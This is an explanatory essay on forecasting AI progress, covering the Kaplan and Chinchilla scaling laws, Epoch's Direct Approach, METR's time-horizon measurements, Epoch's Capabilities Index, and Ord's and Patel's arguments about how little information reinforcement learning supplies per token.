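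Gopher's balance of model size and training text reflected an earlier scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

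Both teams had smooth curves, so smoothness did not show which was right. Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement to the training schedule Kaplan's team used, which they said made runs on less text look worse than they should have. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), attributed much of the gap to Kaplan's team not counting the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a big one.

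Hoffmann's constants also turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from the published graphs, repeated the fit, and found that the published formula fitted those data poorly. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

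| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Amount above E | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Best model size for Chinchilla's compute | 32 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |
| Training tokens per parameter at that size | 93 | 18 |

The last two rows come from minimizing the formula's loss for that budget. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio they had chosen using other methods, and the 2024 constants agree with it far better than the original ones do. The two versions' predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by only 2%, but the gaps between those losses and E differ by more than a third. A fit can therefore predict the next model's loss accurately and still give an unreliable estimate of the curve's limit.

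### What information theory adds to the curve

Cross-entropy is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's KL divergence. The fitted formula is likewise the sum of a constant, E, and two penalties that shrink as training grows. If these parts correspond, E estimates the entropy of text and the two penalties together estimate the KL divergence. The experiments show only that loss is levelling off towards some number, and the reason for treating that number as a property of the text comes from information theory.

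The interpretation holds only if a large enough network with enough data would predict text as well as anything could. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an online post about the forecasting method described below, rejected this premise, arguing that E is only the loss that one architecture and training method would reach in the limit on one body of text, and that other architectures would have other limits.

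If the commenter is right, a limit caused by the architecture would make E too high and the estimated KL divergence too low, because no predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the text. Errors in the fit can make E too high or too low. The 2024 correction raised E by 0.13, about half of Chinchilla's estimated error of 0.25 under the 2022 constants.

### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used this interpretation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their method, the Direct Approach, uses scaling laws to estimate the compute required. Barnett explained it in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) and contrasted it with an earlier model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the compute by comparison with biology.

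An ideal judge deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text would read it one token at a time, knowing the probability that each writer would choose each token. If a person would choose the next token with probability 0.5 and the model with probability 0.4, seeing that token multiplies the odds in favour of a person by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Some tokens lower the odds, but when a person wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the KL divergence per token.

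For Chinchilla, that is 0.25 nats on the 2022 constants. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to reach 100 to 1 needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence. Dividing 4.6 by 0.25 gives about 19 tokens, or roughly one sentence. (The 2024 constants give 29.)

A better model could fool the judge for longer. The judge would need 1,000 tokens, or about two pages, if the divergence fell to 0.0046 nats. When compute is divided optimally between parameters and text, a tenfold increase reduces the divergence by 30% on the 2022 constants and by 34% on the 2024 constants. This small difference compounds, so reaching 0.0046 nats would take about 150 billion times Chinchilla's compute on the 2022 constants and about 400 million times on the 2024 constants.

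Human judges are less perceptive than an ideal one, so Barnett's version includes a model of their ability to tell the texts apart, which lowers the requirement. Getting from there to a date takes several bridging premises:

1. The scaling law holds at budgets far beyond any experiment.
2. E is the entropy of human text, so the rest of the loss measures the model's distance from human writing.
3. A model whose work judges can't distinguish from an expert's can do the expert's job.
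4. The estimate of how far human judges fall short of the ideal is about right.
5. Developers will be able to pay for the compute, at a rate that forecasters can extrapolate.

*Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) identifies the first and third as the key assumptions. It illustrates the third by saying that if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a software repository, the AI can program.

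Barnett writes in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that a model can be superhuman and still easy to distinguish from a person, so he regards the result as an upper bound on how hard the training is. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards models for succeeding at tasks, so a model can become more capable while its writing becomes less like a person's.

The third and fourth premises are in tension. A weaker judge lowers the compute requirement, but fooling a weaker judge is poorer evidence of competence. Most of the tokens in a scientific paper are routine, and a model could imitate all of those while getting the one decisive step wrong. A tired referee might miss that error, though an ideal judge would catch it.

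Epoch AI released an interactive version of the Direct Approach model in May 2023. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default settings gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050, but these defaults extrapolated historical trends and did not represent the staff's overall view. The post also ran the model with estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and subject experts had predicted quantities such as future spending on training. The superforecasters' inputs produced a 53% chance by 2070, but they had given 3.75% when asked directly. The experts' inputs produced 65%, compared with their direct forecast of 16%. Since the forecasters had supplied the inputs themselves, most of the gap between the model's results and their direct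 forecasts came from the bridging premises and the model's other settings.

### From loss to test scores

A less ambitious use of scaling laws is to predict how a larger model will score on a particular test. This is difficult because small models fail almost every problem on a hard test, so there is no trend to extend. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model has the same chance of getting each one right.

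| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of solving the problem | Chance if someone supplies the first five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 70% | 3% | 17% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but on the full problem the first improvement barely shows and the second looks like a sudden jump. Supplying half of the solution makes the early progress measurable.

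van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They gave models help in three ways. They showed the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They repeated the test at many levels of help and found that scores rose smoothly with both help and scale. In its simplest form their law is

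score = 1 / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the level of help, and a, b and c are fitted constants. (The full version has three more constants for the lowest and highest possible scores.) Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The new method was tested on Delphi, a family of language models trained on one recipe at 12 levels of compute. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, it forecast the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was wrong by 13 points. Across several model families and tests, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the ordinary method's worst failure, it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored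 12%, because of two small models that both scored near zero.

The method needs a worked solution to every problem, and Delphi was the only one of the five model families built for this kind of study. The method is also sensitive to chance. With one training run at each compute level instead of several, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Every forecast was for a model in the same family as the models already measured, so the results don't show how to forecast a model trained by a new method.

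One of their side experiments shows how weak the link from loss to performance can be. They took seven models that scored near zero on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and ranked them by their loss on the worked solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is chance, this ranking scored −0.05. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, another such ranking scored only 0.33. Even the "true" ranking depended on the measure, since on Humanity's Last Exam, ranking models by average score barely agreed with ranking them by whether they solved a problem at least once in 50 attempts.

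Forecasters have even worse evidence when no existing model can do the task, even with help. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at a minimal level, but that other kinds of reasoning, such as arguments from evolution, are much better for the rest. It predicts that narrow extrapolation will badly underestimate progress, because most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks AI can't yet do. This argument for theory doesn't depend on pessimism about progress.

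### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids the problem of converting loss into performance because it starts from tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects more than 100 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it uses estimates or times from quality checks.
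3. An AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% time horizon and s describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate of h was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the length at which the model succeeded 80% of the time was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those two figures imply that s is about 0.58, and the same curve would put the 95% horizon at less than two minutes.

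A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had little background on the task, as a new hire would. An employee who knew the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do two hours of that employee's normal work.

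### How fast the horizon is growing

The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks measured. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new task suite changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

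METR published its next suite in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

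| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Since 2024, METR's first suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, METR's second suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Every row describes exponential growth, but the differences in doubling time compound. Over two years, the horizon grows about 100-fold if it doubles every 109 days and nearly 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

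METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Tiny differences in the data therefore produce very different estimates of where growth will stop. This sensitivity is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but the data would look much the same if there were a ceiling a few years ahead.

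Extrapolation can also be too cautious. Another group of researchers measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they made a median prediction that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that the new model's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

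### Where the tasks run out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* included measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks.

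METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, for example, was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, a model only two months older. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, so the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower end, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

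Corrections to the analysis have mattered less so far. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At the same rate of growth, this delays reaching a given horizon by less than six weeks. However, the post notes that the results become more sensitive to modelling choices as the task suite saturates.

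The longer tasks in the November suite raised the ceiling on what it could measure. METR also tested the models' judgment, with less impressive results. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results bear on how widely the trend applies, because METR has established it mainly for work that a program can grade.

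### Does the horizon describe real work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He cites differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, but responds that time horizons in other fields show similar exponential trends, although their absolute lengths differ.

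*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tests this with data from companies. Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap were constant, the trend would still hold, and real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening.

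OpenAI's figures support him at one level of success but not at another. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of agents' success rate on research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 130, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate at which it would take 19 months to double. This calculation is rough, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% figures lie well below the measured range. But it suggests that agents were improving faster at completing long tasks some of the time than at completing short tasks reliably. On METR's suite, by contrast, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

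OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures would understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

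Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note, so no single one can chart a long trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) links many of them together. Its statistical model gives each AI system a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(c − d))

Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the scores of many systems on many benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one has a difficulty of 160, both with a steepness of 0.1. A system with a capability of 150 would score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A system with a capability of 166 would score 93% and 65%. Among systems much better than that, scores would barely differ on the easy benchmark but would still differ on the hard one. Results from systems tested on both place the two benchmarks on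 the same scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and four ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A single score doesn't show differences between subjects. Astra scored 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics, but 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

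Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian report on its research agents also mentions. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year the horizon would double every 130 days, and at 16.4 points every 111 days, both very close to METR's estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured and both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers.

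METR's staff examined Anthropic's own version of the index between August and October 2026 and found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

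METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration, and estimates, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

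Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that now score highest on Epoch's index, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

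## The theoretical evidence: how many bits reinforcement learning supplies

Fitted curves show how fast models have improved, but not why RL should keep up the pace. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a reason to doubt that it will. He counts the bits of information a model could learn from each token it processes in training, and finds that RL supplies a tiny fraction of what pre-training does.

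### Pre-training: from 16 bits per token to 3

For a model that knows nothing, each token of training text supplies about 16 bits, which Ord uses as the upper limit. Early in training, the model learns how often each token occurs, for example that "the" is common and "halcyon" is rare. Once it knows these frequencies, but nothing about context, the next token supplies about 11 bits on average. This number falls further as the model learns to use the preceding text to make better predictions. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pre-training, including the end.

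Ord checks this estimate against the size of GPT-4. A trillion parameters of about 30 bits each could store 3 × 10^13 bits, and the model trained on about 10^13 tokens, so it had room for about 3 bits per token. He says the close match surprised him. The check is weaker than it looks, because it measures how much the network could hold, not how much it learned. Storing each parameter in 16 bits would roughly halve the number of bits per token, although the model might have learned just as much.

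Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token, or 2.8 bits, is close to Ord's figure. But if the scaling law's constant E is the entropy of text, the model's error accounts for only 0.16 to 0.25 nats of that loss, or roughly 0.3 bits. So 0.3 bits per token may be a fairer estimate than 3 of the information that helps a model predict new text.

### RL: at most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, whether the rollout is a one-line answer or a month-long project. Ord quotes the technology writer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

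AI companies don't usually publish the length of their rollouts, so Ord estimates it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics contest, and an updated version from May 2025 used about 23,000. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for the first generation of reasoning models.

For longer tasks, Ord uses METR's tests of OpenAI's model o3. Given up to about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about 1 million tokens per task, and that training on such tasks would need rollouts at least that long.

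At one bit per 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning supplies 0.0001 bits per token. The estimate of 3 bits per token for pre-training is 30,000 times as high. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Information per token in pre-training | Ratio to RL with 10,000-token rollouts | Ratio to RL with 1,000,000-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (untrained model) | 160,000 | 16,000,000 |
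| 3 bits (Ord's estimate for most of training) | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 0.3 bits (Chinchilla's own error only) | 3,000 | 300,000 |

Ord's summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000, which is more cautious than his figures imply. The uncertainty about pre-training changes the ratio greatly, but the ratio is large in every row.

These ratios are per token, but developers pay for compute. For each token, pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter, and RL takes about two more because the model has to generate the token before training on it. RL therefore uses about a third more compute per token, which barely changes a ratio of thousands.

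A developer would need at least 30 trillion rollouts to get as many bits from RL as GPT-4 could get from 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, the model would have to generate 30,000 times as many tokens as it was pre-trained on. RL therefore can't replace pre-training as a source of general knowledge unless the method changes, though it may not need to.

### How the pass rate changes the comparison

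Patel pointed out that Ord's argument covers only half of the problem. He split the efficiency of training into two factors:

bits per unit of compute = samples per unit of compute × bits per sample

A sample is one piece of feedback, such as one next token or one verdict. Long rollouts reduce the number of samples a developer can get from a given amount of compute. Patel argued that, for most of RL training, each sample also carries very few bits.

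He isolated this effect by considering a one-token answer, so that both methods use about the same compute per sample. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is". In supervised learning, such as pre-training, the training signal gives the correct answer, "blue". In RL, the model might guess "halcyon" and then "serendipity", and each time the signal shows only that the guess is wrong. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model would need about 100,000 guesses on average to get one right.

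If the model gives the right answer with probability p, seeing that answer supplies −log₂ p bits. A verdict on the model's own guess supplies, on average, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate p | Supervised learning, −log₂ p (bits) | RL, H(p) (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
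| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a pass rate of 1/100,000, a success would supply 16.6 bits, but nearly every attempt fails, and a failure that was almost certain supplies almost no information. RL therefore supplies very little when the model is worst, which is when supervised learning supplies the most.

On average, a pass/fail verdict can't contain more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess passes. Yet above a pass rate of one half, the formulas give more bits for RL than for supervised learning. At 9/10, for instance, they give 0.47 for RL and 0.15 for supervised learning. The comparison is misleading because −log₂ p is the surprise of one particular answer, whereas H(p) is an average over passes and failures. If the model is right to be 90% sure of "blue", the answer will be something else a tenth of the time, and seeing it then will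 be very informative.

### Why Patel used a logarithmic axis

RL doesn't look bad when the pass rate is plotted on a linear axis. A verdict supplies at least half as much information as the answer whenever the pass rate is above about 0.3, and this range covers 70% of the axis. On a logarithmic axis from 1/100,000 to 1, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, the same range covers only about a tenth.

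Patel thinks the pass rate belongs on a logarithmic axis because he reads scaling laws as implying that every tenfold improvement in it takes the same amount of compute. Going from 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 would take as much compute as going from 1/10,000 to 1/1,000. Equal distances on the chart would then represent equal amounts of compute, and most of a model's training would happen at pass rates where each verdict supplies almost no information.

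That reading is doubtful. If the pass rate follows a power law, each tenfold improvement multiplies total compute by the same factor rather than adding the same amount. If that factor is ten, the last tenfold improvement, from a pass rate of 1/10 to 1, uses 90% of all the compute, and everything below a pass rate of 1/100 uses only 1%. The logarithmic axis shows well how hopeless it would be to train a language model from scratch with RL, but it may exaggerate how much compute developers spend at low pass rates.

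Low pass rates also make training erratic. With eight rollouts per task and a pass rate of 1/100, all eight fail 92% of the time, and a method that compares rollouts within a group then gets no training signal. The occasional success produces a sudden large adjustment. Patel notes that pre-training has the opposite problem, since late in training little is left to learn and the unpredictability of the text obscures it.

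Pre-training raises the pass rate before RL begins, and letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning can raise it further. Developers can also start with easy tasks and move to harder ones as the model improves. In games such as Go, a program that plays against a copy of itself automatically keeps a pass rate near one half, which Patel thinks helps explain why self-play has worked so well.

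High pass rates are a problem too, as Ord mentions in a footnote. Many practical uses need a success rate above 99%, but each verdict carries less information as a model approaches that rate. At a pass rate of 0.99 a verdict carries 0.08 bits, and at 0.999 only 0.01. At 0.8 it still carries 0.72 bits, so this effect can't be the main reason the 80% time horizon has grown so slowly in OpenAI's figures for research tasks.

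### What the ceiling proves

Ord's calculation proves that 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts can't supply more than 1,000 bits. This holds for any neural network and learning rule, so a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm can't exceed the limit. Like the limit on sorting by comparison, it can stop mattering only if developers change the conditions it assumes.

One condition of Ord's ceiling is that the model learns only from whether it succeeded or failed. During a long task, a model may also read documents, error messages and program output, which together contain far more than 1 bit. Outcome-based RL makes little use of this information, because it trains the model to repeat or avoid its own actions, not to predict what it will see. Patel contrasts this with an entrepreneur starting a second company, who learned a great deal from her first company but very little of it from the mere fact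 that it succeeded or failed. Ord's ceiling would not apply to a method that learned from experience in this way.

A more detailed verdict can also carry more information. A mark from 0 to 10 (11 possible values) can carry at most 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even 32 bits would do little to close a million-fold gap. More frequent feedback could help much more. A one-bit verdict on every 1,000 tokens of a million-token rollout would raise the ceiling from 1 bit to 1,000.

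Frequent feedback is hard to provide because someone or something has to judge unfinished work. Patel describes two ways to do this. A value function, like those in Go programs, estimates the final result partway through, so training doesn't have to wait for the end. A process reward model is a separate network that scores the steps of an argument, so it can credit a good start even when the final answer is wrong. Patel cites DeepSeek's report on R1 as evidence that useful scores of this kind have been hard to develop for language models.

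A model may also learn less than the ceiling allows, as Ord acknowledges, so pre-training's higher ceiling doesn't guarantee that it teaches the model more. He then considers how wasteful pre-training would have to be to supply less information per token than RL on very long tasks. If GPT-4 had learned only one bit from every million tokens, it would have gained 10 million bits from 10 trillion tokens, or one bit for every 100,000 parameters. Ten million bits is 1.25 megabytes, about the size of a long novel in plain text. Models evidently know far more facts than one novel could hold, so Ord is almost certainly right that pre-training supplies more information per token.

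### Do more bits mean more ability?

The largest gap in the argument, which Ord raises himself, is that the amount of information in a training signal doesn't determine how useful it is. Success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while much of the text in pre-training has very little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Patel adds that text from the internet rarely includes the thinking behind it. A model can read a correct proof without seeing how the mathematician noticed and repaired a mistake, but RL can reward the model for noticing and repairing mistakes.

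A few bits can make a large difference, as they do when picking the best of eight trained models. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems when it answers immediately and 60% when it checks its work, but checks only one time in ten. Its pass rate is 33%. If training makes it check every time, the pass rate rises to 60%. Choosing between the two habits takes 1 bit in principle, and a few hundred noisy verdicts would probably be enough in practice. The model gains so much because pre-training had already given it the ability to check.

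Another reader of Ord's work applied this point to OpenAI's models by comparing o3 with GPT-4o, an earlier model trained without this kind of RL. o3 was clearly much better, and the reader thought a large difference would remain even after allowing for its longer reasoning. If ability were proportional to the information in the parameters, RL might account for only about a millionth of what o3 can do. That fraction is a guess, but the comparison is enough to rule out a simple proportional relationship between bits and ability.

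Patel grants that the bits from RL are unusually valuable, but says RL supplies them only over a narrow range of pass rates. This would explain why RL seems mostly to draw out abilities that a model already has. That tendency is plausible, but it isn't a permanent limit. Developers can raise a model's pass rate on harder tasks by training it on easier ones first, and repeating this might take the model far beyond where it began.

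### Ord's forecast: deeper but narrower gains

Ord had to reconcile his calculation with RL's obvious success in the preceding year. His best guess was that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn. RL can take a system far past human ability at a particular task, but it may do little for tasks outside the training.

Ord's precedents come from DeepMind's work on games. Its programs for Atari video games quickly became superhuman, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. DeepMind ended up with a general method for producing specialized programs. Its Go program could beat any human but, as Ord puts it, couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child.

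Pre-training text, by contrast, covered thousands of other skills for every one that developers wanted, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. A model that scored better on one benchmark had therefore usually improved in many untested areas too. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found abilities that the developers hadn't known about. Ord expected far fewer such surprises as RL grew, and expected progress on targeted benchmarks to mean less than it once did. He added in a later comment that RL improves only abilities that a checker can verify and that companies care enough about to train.

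This forecast is more specific than a general prediction of a slowdown, and it is compatible with steep trends on the benchmarks that developers target. But learning from few bits doesn't imply that the gains will be narrow. The model that learned to check its work needed very little information to do so, and the habit could help it in mathematics, programming and law. Counting bits can't distinguish such a habit from a trick that works on only one kind of puzzle.

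Patel suggested a mechanism that would make narrow tricks more likely. Suppose a general method appears in one rollout in 1,000 and succeeds 90% of the time, while a shortcut appears in one rollout in five and succeeds 60% of the time. In a batch of 64 rollouts, the shortcut will appear about 13 times, but the general method has only a 6% chance of appearing at all. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut, which makes the general method even rarer. Patel thinks this could explain why models that excel in programming contests still leave foreseeable bugs in larger projects.

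Patel's mechanism depends on which methods the model tries, and it would operate even if rollouts were short. He suggests that longer tasks might weaken it, since shortcuts may fail on them more often, but he worries that checkable rewards will still miss general good judgment.

A less theoretical explanation for narrow gains is that developers have trained on a narrow set of tasks. Amodei takes roughly this view when he predicts that RL will generalise as training broadens. If he is right, models should improve on unfamiliar tasks as developers add variety, even though each verdict still carries at most 1 bit. Ord's argument implies instead that developers will have to keep training each ability separately.

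### A lower line or a flatter one?

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, connects the number of bits RL supplies to how capabilities grow. Using OpenAI's charts and some rough conversions, Ord estimated that RL compute would have to increase a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. He wrote that this poor scaling "fits with the extreme information inefficiency of RL training", which he estimated supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data on RL scaling as thin.

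Under the online version of the essay, a commenter whom Ord addresses only as Jacob objected to that connection. Suppose a model's score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute C:

score = a + b log₁₀ C

If RL extracts only 1/10,000 as much information from each unit of compute, it behaves as though the developer had spent C/10,000:

score = a + b log₁₀(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b log₁₀ C

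The line moves down by 4b points, but its slope is still b. If b is 10, RL starts 40 points behind but still gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. A constant inefficiency, however large, therefore can't explain why RL would give smaller returns to each further increase in compute.

Hilton (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found a similar pattern in a toy task based on images of handwritten digits. Changing the task's horizon length mostly changed the coefficient of a scaling law and not its exponent, so on a logarithmic chart the line moved but kept nearly the same slope. A toy task is weak evidence about language models, but the result shows that a longer horizon doesn't have to make scaling worse.

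For the slope to fall, RL has to become less efficient as training proceeds, and to do so faster than pre-training does. The commenter considered three ways this could happen:

- **Accuracy.** Verdicts carry less information as the pass rate approaches 100%. He wasn't sure that this affects RL more than pre-training, and harder tasks can offset it.
- **Length.** Harder tasks need longer chains of reasoning, so each verdict costs more tokens. He thought this clearly counts against RL.
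- **Overfitting.** A model can become too closely adapted to its training tasks, so further training helps less on the benchmark. He thought this also counted against RL at the time, but that developers could reduce it with more and better tasks.

He expected overfitting to decrease for economic reasons. While RL compute was cheap, developers had little reason to pay for more tasks. As compute becomes a larger expense, spending on tasks becomes better value, and the slope should move back towards that of pre-training.

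### How longer rollouts halve the slope

Ord replied with data from DeepSeek's report on R1. Over about 8,000 training steps, the average response grew roughly linearly from 500 tokens to 9,000, or about one token per step. Each step therefore took more compute than the one before.

If length is proportional to the number of steps completed, the compute needed for each step is too. The total compute for T steps is then proportional to 1 + 2 + 3 + … + T, which is approximately T²/2, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. The table assumes that the score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in steps, and sets the compute for the first 1,000 steps to 1.

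| Training steps | Compute if length is constant | Compute if length grows linearly | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
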